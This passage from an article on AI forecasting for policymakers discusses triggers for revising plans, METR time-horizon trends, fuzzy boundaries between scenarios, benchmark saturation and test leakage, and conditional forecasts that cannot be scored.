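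### Deciding in advance when to think again

Few ministries will recalculate their probabilities every month. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers, which are observations that require planners to reconsider. Their two examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either occurred, planners would need to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

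The first trigger could come in about May 2027. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, its 50% time horizon will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, by then. But Sarma and colleagues don't say how often the systems must succeed, and reaching 80 hours at an 80% success rate would take longer.

The second is harder to check. A company could count automated research by tasks, by hours or by the value of the results, and each would give a different share. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to develop standard ways to track this share, but recognise that none may want to publish its figures first, because they could help competitors or attract regulators.

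A usable trigger specifies the measure, the level, who will measure it and what happens next. The right measure depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety rules should be based on what AI can do and how far that changes existing risks, while help for workers can be based on job losses and changes in productivity. The labour ministry might therefore expand its small programme if graduate unemployment rises by two percentage points within a year, whatever METR reports. That trigger would come too late if jobs disappeared within months, so the ministry may want an earlier one for preparing the expansion and a later one for funding it.

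### Where the numbers break down

Exclusive scenarios need boundaries, but what actually happens may match parts of more than one scenario. By the end of 2030, AI could write software as well as in the rapid scenario while robots still struggle with dishwashers. Karger and colleagues told people to choose the best overall match, so the scenario chosen would depend on how much weight each judge gave to robots.

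The two outer scenarios also cover more outcomes than their descriptions suggest. *A major flaw* objects that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. If AI hardly improved, that outcome would still count as slow, because slow is the closest of the three scenarios. A ministry that planned for the slow scenario as written could therefore be surprised by a future with much less progress, even though the panel had formally included that future in the slow scenario.

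Yes-or-no questions have the same difficulty. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but a minister who wanted to know whether governments would intervene would probably have counted it.

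Indicators can also stop measuring what they used to. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score too high for further progress to show. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability. Changing the test can also raise a model's result without any change in its ability, as when METR's new tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

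Planners can reduce this problem by using secret or regularly refreshed questions, watching several indicators and deciding in advance what to do if a test changes.

The hardest limit to remove is that many conditional forecasts will never be scored. If 2030 turns out to be a moderate year, which the economists on average gave an 86% chance, nobody can check what they expected after rapid progress. Asking more questions about the rapid scenario doesn't help, because they would all be void too. Questions with different conditions, such as whether a particular law passes or a particular company releases its next model by June, would give forecasters a partial record. That record would still be weak evidence about their forecasts for rapid progress, because someone who is good at predicting the effects of a law may be bad at predicting an economy unlike any before it.
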